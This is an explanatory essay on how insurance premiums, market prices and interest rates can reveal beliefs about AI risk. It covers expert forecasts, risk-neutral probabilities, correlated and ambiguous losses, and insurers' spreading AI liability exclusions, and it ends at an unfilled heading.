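# Reading beliefs about AI risk from insurance, interest rates and other financial behaviour

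## What can a price reveal about a belief?

Insurance premiums, bond yields and share prices all depend partly on what the people trading them expect to happen. Economists often work backwards from a price to the expectations behind it, and some now do this for artificial intelligence (AI). They look at which AI losses insurers cover and at what price, what lenders demand from the companies building data centres, and how long-term interest rates move, and try to infer what people on both sides of these deals believe about AI's dangers. The method is appealing because people disagree widely when asked directly.

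### What people say when asked

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs long-term panels of forecasters, asked AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows that the answers depended heavily on how fast the experts assumed AI would improve before 2030. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' answers without any such assumption, and the median forecast of four leading AI models that the institute now polls automatically.

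| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Other people give much higher numbers. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers. The mean is about three times the median, which suggests a lot of disagreement, with a minority of very high answers pulling the average up. The self-selected audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer between 40% and 60% before anyone had spoken. Neel Nanda, a research scientist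 at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, puts it at 25% within the next few decades, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, 168 forecasters in mid-2026 gave only a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can.

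Forecasters also disagree about when that arrival will be. Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI system in November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave an 80% chance that most of their panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, their median year was 2050, while superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, said 2047. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

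Some of the spread comes from how the question is worded. When the institute asked about a much smaller event, AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the experts' median rose to 62% and the superforecasters' to 70%, while the general public said 35%. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a survey of 272 experts, respondents put the chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. But the study counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, so the word can refer to an event on the scale of a very bad hurricane.

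Track records don't settle whom to believe. Collective forecasts generally do quite well. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which forecasts mostly matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. The record on AI is worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Experts underestimated it too. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had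 solved hundreds of other important open problems. But someone can be wrong about the speed of AI progress and still be right about its dangers, and no one will ever score a forecast of extinction.

### From a price to a probability

Survey respondents lose nothing if their answers turn out to be wrong. Economists can instead infer what people want or believe from choices that require them to give something up, an approach called revealed preference. If a homeowner says that the street never floods but pays for flood insurance, an economist will give more weight to the purchase than to the statement.

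Reading beliefs from market prices relies on the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect available information, so that no one can reliably profit from it. Prices come to reflect information because traders compete to profit from it. If a contract trades at $6 and someone has good reason to think it is worth $9, that person will keep buying until the price is no longer a bargain. Economists have long disputed how closely real markets fit the hypothesis, but if markets fit it even roughly, a price combines what many informed people know, which no single interview could do.

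Even in a perfectly efficient market, though, a price is not a probability. Take a contract that pays $100 if some disaster happens within the year and nothing if it doesn't, and suppose it costs $6. The tempting conclusion is that traders put the chance of disaster at 6%. That would follow if a dollar were worth the same to them with or without the disaster. Usually it isn't, because people who have just lost a house or a job need the dollar more. Economists capture this with the stochastic discount factor: the value today of one extra unit of consumption in a given future state, high in hard times and low in plenty. Write *p* for the probability that traders believe in and *m* for the discount factor in the disaster. Then

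price = *p* × *m* × $100

and the price pins down only the product of *p* and *m*. Leaving interest aside (suppose that a guaranteed dollar next year costs a dollar today), the same $6 fits all of these beliefs:

| Value of a dollar in the disaster, against a dollar today | Believed probability | Expected payout | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 6% | $6 | $0 |
| 2 times | 3% | $3 | $3 |
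| 3 times | 2% | $2 | $4 |

The 6% in the top row is the risk-neutral probability, the one a price implies if the analyst allows for no risk premium. The risk premium is whatever a buyer or seller of risk earns beyond the expected loss. In the bottom row the buyer expects to get back $2 on average and pays $6 anyway, and the seller keeps the extra $4 for agreeing to pay out at the worst possible time. With many possible states instead of two, the same split reads

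price = average *m* × average payout + covariance of *m* and the payout

where the covariance is positive for anything that pays in hard times, like insurance, and negative for anything that pays in good ones, like most shares.

*m* can be calculated from a common textbook model in which the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to some power of consumption. The power represents how much people dislike risk, and economists disagree about its value. With a power of three, *m* is about two for a disaster that cuts consumption by a fifth and about three for one that cuts it by 30%. Turning the $6 into a probability therefore requires an assumption about how bad traders expect the disaster to be, which is much of what people dispute about AI.

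The error goes in the opposite direction for good outcomes. Suppose the $6 contract pays its $100 in a boom, when everyone is richer and an extra dollar is worth only half as much as today. Then 6 = *p* × 0.5 × 100, and the believed probability is 12%, double the risk-neutral one. An analyst who ignores the risk premium will therefore overstate how likely traders think an AI disaster is and understate how likely they think an AI boom is.

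Changes in a price are easier to interpret than its level. If the price rises from $6 to $9 while *m* stays the same, the believed probability has risen by half, whatever the value of *m*. Much of the better evidence from markets relies on this method, which fails whenever the news that changes people's beliefs also changes how much they would value the money.

### Four conditions, and a market that comes close to meeting them

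A price gives a clean reading of belief under four conditions:

1. The payout depends on the event itself, and not on something loosely connected to it. A chip maker's shares can fall for dozens of reasons that have nothing to do with AI being dangerous.
2. Someone is there to collect, and someone solvent is there to pay.
3. People who know something about the event trade, with enough money to move the price.
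4. The analyst knows the risk premium, or has grounds to think that it stayed constant over the period in question.

Weather futures do well on all four. These contracts trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and pay according to the temperature at a named airport over a month. Summer contracts count cooling degree days, the number of degrees by which each day's average temperature exceeds 65°F, added up over the month. A day averaging 85°F counts for 20. Winter contracts count heating degree days, which measure the shortfall below 65°F in the same way. Each degree day is worth $20. A trader who buys a July contract at 300 cooling degree days pays $6,000, and makes $600 if the month totals 330 cooling degree days.

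Schlenker and Taylor (2021), in *Market expectations of a warming climate*, used the prices of these contracts for eight US cities between 2001 and 2020 to test whether people with money at stake expected the climate to warm. To separate beliefs about the climate from short-term weather forecasts, they took each contract's average price in the fourth week before its month began. Forecasts beat the seasonal average for only about two weeks ahead, so traders at that point have little to go on except the climate. They then fitted a straight line to these average prices across the years, with a separate baseline for each city and calendar month.

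The price of a contract for a summer month rose by about 2.4 cooling degree days a year, or roughly 50 over the whole period, which adds $1,000 to the payout of one contract. Winter prices fell by about one heating degree day a year. Airport temperature records showed cooling degree days rising by about three a year and heating degree days falling by about two, but they varied so much from year to year that the difference from the market's trend is not statistically significant. Climate models gave comparable trends. Across cities and months, price trends matched the models more closely than they matched the local temperature record, so traders seem to have been using climate science and not just extrapolating from recent summers.

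The oddest result is that February futures prices in the north-eastern cities moved towards colder weather, which neither the station records nor the older climate models showed. Schlenker and Taylor connect this to newer research on how shifts in the polar vortex, a mass of cold air over the Arctic, can chill that part of the country in late winter. They find an uptick in prices in the winter of 2007–08, right after two papers on the mechanism came out. One uptick is weak evidence, but we would expect one if informed people set the price.

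The short-run evidence is better. Prices reflected unusual weather up to two weeks before it arrived, and daily price changes predicted the temperature 4 to 11 days later. The separate baselines would absorb a constant risk premium, so only a premium that drifted steadily for twenty years could have produced the trend by itself. The weakness is thin trading. In about half the observations, the price didn't move during the week in question, although dropping these left the trend about the same.

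In a VoxEU column, two economists argued that anyone who doubted the warming trend could profit by betting against it, and that few people seemed willing to. This is a good example of revealed preference, but the bets cover only the next few weeks. BloombergQuint's *Markets Don't Buy Republican Skepticism on Climate Change* pointed out that investors might recognise warming as it happens and still not believe the more extreme long-run scenarios. A contract on next month's temperature can't show whether they believe those scenarios, and most of the argument about AI is also about the long run.

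### Four outcomes that go by the name of AI risk

No traded contract tracks AI risk as neatly as weather futures track cooling degree days. Prices are also harder to interpret because "AI risk" can mean any of four outcomes, and different instruments pay out on different ones.

The most familiar AI risk is an ordinary loss, in which an AI system makes a mistake and someone loses money or gets hurt. For example, a chatbot might give ruinous advice, or a software agent might delete a company's records. Liability and other business insurance pays for these losses if the policy covers AI. For larger accidents, of the kind the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance, investors could in theory use catastrophe bonds, whose holders lose their principal if a defined disaster occurs.

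Overinvestment is a different risk. AI can work as intended and still ruin its investors if companies have borrowed and built more than customers will ever pay for. A credit default swap, a contract that pays if a named borrower defaults, covers part of that risk, as does a put option, which gains value when a share price falls. Someone who buys either may have no opinion on whether AI is dangerous.

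Very fast growth would reward people who own the right shares, or call options on them, which gain value when the share price rises. Economists use the term transformative AI for AI that changes living standards on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, or ends in human extinction. Transformative AI that brought fast growth should also affect real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation). On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, the economist Basil Halperin discussed why real rates might rise if markets expected transformative AI. A trader who agreed could bet on this by selling long-dated TIPS, US Treasury bonds whose payments rise with inflation, because their prices fall when real rates rise.

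A bet on human extinction can't pay out, since nobody would be left to collect. A belief that extinction is likely could therefore affect markets only through what people do beforehand, such as saving less, which would tend to push real interest rates up. Expecting to be rich would also tend to push them up, so a rise in real rates could come from either belief. Share prices are ambiguous too, since an AI company's shares might fall because investors fear a glut of data centres, a costly lawsuit or a new law. An insurance policy is easier to interpret, because its wording has to specify which events the insurer will pay for.

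## How does an insurer decide what to charge, or to refuse?

An insurer starts from the expected loss, the probability of each loss times its size, added up. No insurer can charge only that for long, because premiums also have to pay the staff and reward the investors whose money would cover claims in a bad year. Suppose a firm pays $50,000 for a year's cover against mistakes by its AI systems, up to a limit of $1 million. With invented but plausible figures, the premium might break down like this:

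| Part of the premium | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected claims | $30,000 |
| Commissions, staff and other expenses | $12,000 |
| Return to investors for capital held against bad years | $4,000 |
| Margin for not knowing the odds | $3,000 |
| Extra profit | $1,000 |

Only the top line reflects how dangerous the insurer thinks AI is. An outsider usually sees the total, and perhaps the share the insurer expects to spend on claims, which is 60% here.

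Working backwards, 60% of $50,000 is $30,000, which is 3% of the $1 million limit. If every claim were for the full amount, the insurer would be putting the yearly chance of one at 3%. If some claims are smaller, part of the $30,000 pays for those, and the chance of a total loss must be lower. So 3% is a ceiling. But it is a ceiling only on total losses, and the chance of some claim or other could be much higher:

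| Share of premium expected to go on claims | Chance of a claim if all are for $1 million | If they average $500,000 | If they average $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 4% | 20% |
| 60% | 3% | 6% | 30% |
| 80% | 4% | 8% | 40% |

(The table assumes no more than one claim a year.) The same $50,000 fits anything from 2% to 40%.

Someone who doesn't know what share of the premium is meant to cover claims can still use the whole premium to get an upper bound on the insurer's estimate. An insurer that doesn't plan to lose money must think the chance of a total loss is at most 5%, or slightly more if it can invest the premium for a few years before paying. The price doesn't indicate how far losses might exceed the limit. If the chance of a loss above $1 million stayed the same, the policy would cost the same whether the worst case was $2 million or $2 billion.

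A premium also depends on how often things go wrong and how badly, and for AI the two may be moving in opposite directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes an index of AI incidents that roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. Use of the most advanced AI systems grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. But the worst incidents became more serious, from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. The index uses noisy public data and comes from a company in the AI insurance business. If it is roughly right, premiums could rise even as AI gets more reliable.

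### Ten thousand failures, or one

Suppose the insurer sells this policy to 10,000 firms, each with a 3% chance of a total loss, and the losses are independent. It should expect 300 claims, costing $300 million. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 17 claims, so it would get more than 350 claims only about one year in 500. Premiums bring in $500 million, which leaves enough to pay 380 claims after $120 million of expenses, so the insurer hardly needs its investors' money.

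Now suppose all 10,000 firms rely on the same AI model. Each year there is a 3% chance that the model fails and causes a total loss at every firm, and otherwise nobody claims. The expected loss is still $300 million, but the insurer pays either nothing or $10 billion.

To be sure of paying, the insurer needs $1 million on hand for each policy, and whatever the premium doesn't provide has to come from investors. Say they want an average return 8 percentage points above what safe assets pay, since they could lose everything. Leaving out expenses, the premium *P* for a believed probability *p* is then

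*P* = *p* × $1,000,000 + 8% × ($1,000,000 − *P*)

With *p* at 3%, the premium is about $102,000, more than three times the expected loss. With *p* at 0.1%, the premium is still $75,000, although the expected loss is only $1,000. Cutting the probability by a factor of thirty lowers the premium by only about a quarter. An outsider who assumed that 60% of the $75,000 was for expected claims would conclude that the insurer put the chance of disaster at 4.5%, 45 times its actual estimate.

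Selling more policies reduces the insurer's relative risk only when losses are independent. With a million independent policies, the standard deviation falls from about 6% of expected claims to 0.6%. If the same failure affects every policyholder, each new policy adds another $1 million to the claims the insurer has to pay.

Real insurers can do better than this example, because they can use the same capital to cover both a hurricane and a model failure, which are unlikely to happen in the same year. They can also pass part of the risk to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. Trout and colleagues think private markets could absorb AI catastrophes costing low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. So the industry as a whole could absorb a $10 billion loss, although it would ruin many individual insurers if they bore it alone.

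The assumption that everyone depends on the same model is only a mild exaggeration, since three providers account for more than 80% of business deployments. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that this concentration was the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb one very large AI loss but could not readily price an AI provider's mistake that hit many customers at once. An insurer with too many policies exposed to hurricanes in Florida can sell more in Ohio, but selling elsewhere does less to protect it from a shared model's failure, because the firms that use the model are spread across every industry and region.

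Insurers sometimes charge too little for cover against correlated losses. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of insurers that guaranteed complex mortgage securities before 2008 without being able to assess them, some of which needed bailouts. A low premium therefore shows at most that the insurer thought the risk was small.

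### When nobody knows the odds

So far we have assumed that the insurer knows the probability, but for AI it doesn't. Economists call a probability ambiguous when there is too little data to estimate it precisely, or when experts disagree about it.

When the probability of a loss is ambiguous, even independent losses behave as if they were correlated. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each insured for $1 million. One expert says each customer has a 1% chance of a total loss, another says 5%, and the insurer finds them equally credible. It expects 300 claims on average, but it will get about 100 if the first expert is right and about 500 if the second is. Its bill would then be about $200 million below or above what it expects, compared with a typical deviation of $17 million from luck alone. Selling more policies doesn't help, because the same error affects all of them, so a cautious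 insurer has good reason to charge extra.

Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, tested how much extra. They wrote to 1,165 professional actuaries, the people who calculate premiums, and about 40% sent back usable answers. Each actuary had to price a one-year warranty on a computer component that cost $100 to repair. Some read that experts agreed on the probability of failure. Others read that the experts disagreed and that they should not be at all confident in their own best estimate, which was the same number. The researchers also varied whether components failed independently or all together. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, report the median answers for 100,000 computers and a 1% chance of failure, which convert to these prices for an expected loss of $1:

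| Median price per computer | Independent failures | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on 1% | $1.05 | $1.22 |
| Experts disagree, best estimate 1% | $2.00 | $11.11 |

The bottom-right price is remarkable because, in the standard theory of rational choice, disagreement shouldn't affect it at all. If all the components fail together, the whole batch is a single gamble, and an even mix of 1% and 5% is no different from a flat 3%. Yet disagreement multiplied the median price by nine. A price of $11.11 implies a probability of 11%, though the actuaries had just read that their best estimate was 1%. Only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version, and the average price rose less than the median, roughly threefold.

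Of the 70 actuaries who explained their reasoning on the form, 20 charged exactly the expected loss, 30 charged more without saying how they chose the figure, and 15 multiplied the expected loss by an explicit safety factor. One used 1.25 and labelled it "Conf factor", presumably for confidence. Dietz and Niehoerster (2019) also describe the industry as relying on simple rules of thumb here. *Ambiguity and insurance*, a working paper from the London School of Economics, offers a more principled account, in which the insurer maximises profit while keeping its chance of ruin acceptable across the range of estimates. But to infer an insurer's belief from its price under this account, an outsider would need to know both the range and how much the insurer disliked that uncertainty.

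Underwriters, who decide whether to offer a policy and at what price, add margins of their own. Kunreuther and colleagues report a survey that drew 171 completed questionnaires from 43 insurance companies. Kunreuther, Meszaros and colleagues (1995) later published it as *Ambiguity and underwriter decision processes*. The underwriters priced cover for an unnamed hazard and for either an earthquake or a leaking underground chemical tank, leaving out expenses and profit. With a best estimate of a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, the expected loss was always $10,000, but the premiums for the tank came out much higher:

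| Premium for the tank | Loss is $1 million | Loss is between $0 and $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on 1% | $17,500 | $24,400 |
| Experts disagree, best estimate 1% | $27,000 | $32,300 |

The underwriters wanted to charge 75% more than the expected loss even when the probability and size of the loss were undisputed, and more than three times as much when both were in doubt. Their prices for the other two hazards followed the same pattern.

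A later experiment found a smaller effect. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 people at US insurers, mostly actuaries, to price fire, flood and hurricane cover on homes that would each bring a $100,000 claim if badly damaged. In one version, two risk-modelling firms agreed on a 1% chance of damage; in another, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%; and in the third, one said 0.5% and the other 2%. Average one-year premiums were $1,281 when the firms agreed on 1%, $1,596 when both gave the range and $1,668 when they disagreed, so ambiguity added 25% to 30%. The difference between the last two premiums was not statistically significant.

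Part of that increase may simply reflect a higher expected loss. The midpoint of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer who averaged the two figures would expect to lose $1,250 instead of $1,000 and would charge 25% more even if ambiguity did not concern them. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this by subtracting the expected loss from each premium, but they subtracted $1,125 instead of $1,250. With the correct figure, the average margin above expected loss is $632 for an agreed probability, $857 for a range and $823 for a disagreement. Ambiguity still seems to raise the price, but by less than they reported.

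All these prices are hypothetical, and the insurers faced no competition when they gave them. Competition might reduce the margins, but it can also increase them. The lowest bid for a risk that nobody understands probably comes from the insurer that underestimated it most, so each bidder has a reason to add a bit more. Margins can also compound within the business. If an actuary, an underwriter and a reinsurer each add 25% without knowing about the others, the final price is 95% too high.

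### Why refuse a small risk?

Six of the actuaries in the warranty study refused to quote, and five of those six were pricing the version in which the probability was disputed and the components all failed together. In a follow-up interview about a similar case, where the best estimate of the probability was 10%, another actuary wanted either to refuse or to charge "near 100 cents to the dollar". Insurance at that price is pointless, because the premium is nearly as large as the payout and the customer could put the money in the bank instead.

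Interviews by Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that when experts disagreed or a risk was unfamiliar, reinsurers would probably still write the policy and might charge more. They tended to decline at any price when they suspected that something important was missing, or couldn't tell how good their information was. These findings were preliminary, and only 9% of the reinsurers had answered the accompanying survey. AI would present both problems, because experts disagree about it and an insurer usually can't inspect the model that its customer relies on.

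Claims records would help, but they go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, which means it grows about eightfold over a one-year policy. Insurers can sometimes manage with little data, and the same paper notes that by the 1970s they priced nuclear power plants remarkably accurately from very little experience. But a nuclear plant changes much less from one year to the next than AI does.

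Customers often know more about their own risk than the insurer does. Suppose half the firms that want cover have a 1% chance of losing $1 million, half have a 5% chance, and the insurer can't tell them apart. It charges everyone $30,000 plus expenses. Many of the lower-risk firms, whose expected loss is only $10,000, decide to go without cover, and the insurer then has to charge the remaining firms closer to $50,000. Because of this adverse selection, the price may reflect the riskiest customers rather than the typical one. Moral hazard adds to the problem, because an insured firm has less reason to pay someone to check what its AI is doing.

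Insurers normally deal with both problems by requiring precautions, but the usual ones don't fit AI very well. For *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Hinton (2026) interviewed Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence about AI risk. Kenneally had reviewed 357 publicly reported AI incidents and found that no standard cybersecurity measure would have helped in 329 of them.

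Unsettled law is another reason to refuse. If courts haven't decided who pays when an AI agent gives bad advice, the insurer can't know how much it will owe in claims, and a single ruling could raise the cost of every policy at once. An insurer may also have to refuse a risk it would otherwise accept because no reinsurer will share it. In the United States, state regulators can reject premiums as excessive in many lines of insurance, and an insurer that can't charge what it thinks it needs may choose not to sell.

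An insurer's refusal to offer cover may have little to do with expecting a disaster soon. As of 1993, earthquake cover in California had been profitable, but most insurers were reluctant to offer it widely because one very large quake could bankrupt them.

Suppose none of the 10,000 firms that share a model will pay more than $60,000 for cover. An insurer that insists on being able to pay every claim needs $102,000 if it believes the chance of failure is 3%, and $75,000 if it believes the chance is 0.1%, so it refuses in both cases. It would need at least $74,000 however small it believed the chance to be. An insurer that accepts a small risk of bankruptcy might hold no capital against a failure it considers rare enough, and sell the same cover for little more than its expenses. Anyone who sees an insurer refuse on these grounds can therefore infer at most that it didn't consider the failure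 rare enough to ignore.

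## Which AI losses do insurers exclude, and which do they cover?

Most business insurance policies today don't mention AI, so they generally cover harm caused by AI if they would cover the same harm from another cause. The industry calls this silent AI cover, and it can be fairly broad. *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, by insurance lawyers at Jones Day, argues that general or product liability insurance should often pay when a self-driving car has an accident, and that employment insurance may pay when an AI hiring tool discriminates. A cyber or property policy might also pay for business a company loses when its AI logistics system fails.

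Insurers haven't priced most of this cover. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the Washington think tank CSIS cites an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents sits in silent cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells explicit AI cover, made the estimate with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

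Lyons (2026) recalls in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers discovered about twenty years ago that their ordinary policies were paying for hacking and data breaches. They excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies. Since 2025 they have started to do the same with AI.

### The three Verisk forms

American insurers usually base their liability policies on standard forms drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a law firm's figure that ISO forms underlie about 82% of US property and casualty policies, so a new ISO exclusion can spread quickly.

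The AI exclusions amend commercial general liability insurance, the policy an ordinary business buys in case it hurts someone or damages their property. Coverage A of that policy pays for bodily injury and property damage. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which, as the law firm Lathrop GPM explains, includes defamation, invasion of privacy and taking someone else's advertising ideas. Since January 2026 insurers have had three optional forms to choose from:

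| Form | Cover it amends | Losses it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability, Coverages A and B | Bodily injury, property damage, personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability, Coverage B only | Personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations (goods already sold and jobs already finished) | Bodily injury and property damage |

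PropertyCasualty360 (2025) printed the wording, which is short. In CG 40 47, one sentence removes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI from Coverage A, and a matching sentence does the same for Coverage B. All three forms define generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and that can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. Verisk adapted this definition from ones that government bodies and state insurance regulators already used, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by Big “I”, an association of independent insurance agents.

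The definition is broader than the name suggests. It arguably covers a model that only returns a fraud score, because the score could count as a "response". The phrase "arising out of" is also broad, because it sets no minimum for how much the AI contributed. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a builder who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to an accident, the insurer could refuse the whole claim.

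The forms also don't affect coverage for many AI losses. General liability insurance doesn't normally cover purely financial losses, so CG 40 47 makes no difference when a chatbot's bad investment advice loses someone money. The adviser's professional liability (errors and omissions) policy would cover that loss unless its insurer had added its own exclusion. Cyber policies and policies that protect company directors are also separate from general liability insurance.

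PropertyCasualty360 describes the forms as a clarification, saying that standard general liability policies were never written with generative AI in mind, but adds that attaching one will generally reduce a customer's cover. A policyholder's lawyer could use that second statement to argue that the cover already existed. The same ISO update also introduced optional exclusions for assault and battery and for human trafficking.

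### W.R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

W.R. Berkley, a large American commercial insurer, wrote its own wording and went much further. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, from 2025, reproduces the full text. Set against the broadest Verisk form, it looks like this:

| | Verisk's CG 40 47 | Berkley's absolute exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Type of policy | General liability | Directors' and officers', errors and omissions, fiduciary liability |
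| Technology | Generative AI | Any machine-based system that infers how to turn inputs into predictions, content, recommendations or decisions |
| Connection to AI | The injury or damage arises out of it | The claim arises out of its use by anyone, or its alleged use |
| Losses removed | Injury, damage, and personal and advertising injury | Anything the policy would otherwise pay for |

Berkley's definition follows the OECD's general definition of AI. It would include spam filters and credit scores, which most companies have relied on for years.

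Liability insurers usually pay for legal defence as well as damages, even when the accusation turns out to be false. Because Berkley's wording includes the word "alleged", a policyholder could lose cover for its legal defence when a plaintiff wrongly blames AI.

The exclusion also lists examples, some of which have little to do with AI going wrong. One is a company's failure to notice that someone else used AI to create a document or message, which could apply when a deepfake fools an accountant. Another is a promise a chatbot made to a customer. Berkley also excludes claims over what a company has told people about AI, including its assessment of the threat AI poses to its business. National Law Review expects insurers to use the wording first against "AI washing" suits, in which shareholders accuse a company of exaggerating its use of AI, whether or not the AI harmed anybody.

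### Filed, approved, attached, upheld

To use an exclusion, an insurer first files the wording with each state, which then approves it or lets it take effect. The insurer still has to attach the wording to a customer's policy. If the customer later disputes a refused claim, a court decides whether the exclusion applies. There is less evidence about each step than about the one before it. Press reports often treat the initial filing as if customers had already lost their cover.

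Filing is the easiest step to measure. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, W.R. Berkley, Great American and Fairfax Financial. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 filing records in 49 states and the District of Columbia by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. If a record means one form in one state, an insurer that files a single form everywhere creates about fifty records, so the total would amount to roughly 80 nationwide filings.

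Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* summarises data from the filing tracker Insuraviews. Between January and late April, seven insurers made over 60% of the AI exclusion filings, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28%. About 40% of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which start paying only when a customer's main policy reaches its limit, so insurers seem to have concentrated first on the largest claims.

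State filings don't show every exclusion, because surplus lines insurers, which take on risks that ordinary insurers turn down, generally don't need a state's approval for their policy wording. The agents' association reports that some of these insurers already exclude AI.

An insurer can file an AI exclusion without committing to use it. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, which relays a Financial Times report, AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI is a far-reaching technology and that related claims will probably increase. But AIG also said it had no current plans to use the exclusion, according to CSIS.

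Regulators have mostly allowed these exclusions. In April 2026 The Information's *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage* first reported that states were approving them. CSIS and PYMNTS both cite its figure, an approval rate above 80%, and PYMNTS adds that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. Insuraviews found that states had approved only about 41% of AI exclusions by late April, but had rejected less than 1%. The other filings were presumably still pending, or were in states where an insurer may use a form if the regulator doesn't object in time. Of the filings that states had decided, they had approved more than 97%. By the end of July, 2,369 of the 4,078 records, or 58%, were in force.

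When states rejected an exclusion, they objected to overly broad wording, a missing or inadequate definition of generative AI, conflicts with new state AI laws, or language that removed the insurer's duty to defend its customer in court.

"In force" here means that the insurer may use the form. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cited the same 2,369 records in September, but its headline is wrong because the records are filings rather than policies. The number of policies with the exclusion could be far higher, since insurers can attach one approved form to any number of policies, or it could be quite low. The agents' association describes an approved form as a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters use case by case, perhaps only for their riskiest customers.

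There still seems to be no public count of how many business policies carry an AI exclusion, even though most policies last a year and nearly all have come up for renewal since January 2026. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the exclusion forms, said in July that he didn't yet know how many insurers were adopting them. A year earlier, a co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI insurance, had predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately.

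At least some insurers have excluded AI losses. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes a policy that excludes claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use" of generative AI by the customer. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) notes that customers can often negotiate such wording away, especially if the insurer values their business. Brokers have also pushed back. In October, John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

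Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM who specialises in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that no leading case had yet shown how judges would interpret the AI exclusions. Lyons, writing for the magazine's December issue, still expects the court fights rather than reporting any. Policyholders would start with an advantage, because American courts generally read exclusions narrowly and resolve unclear wording in the customer's favour. PYMNTS also relays an argument that some exclusions are so broad that they could leave the customer with a policy that pays for almost nothing.

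### Insurers that agree to pay

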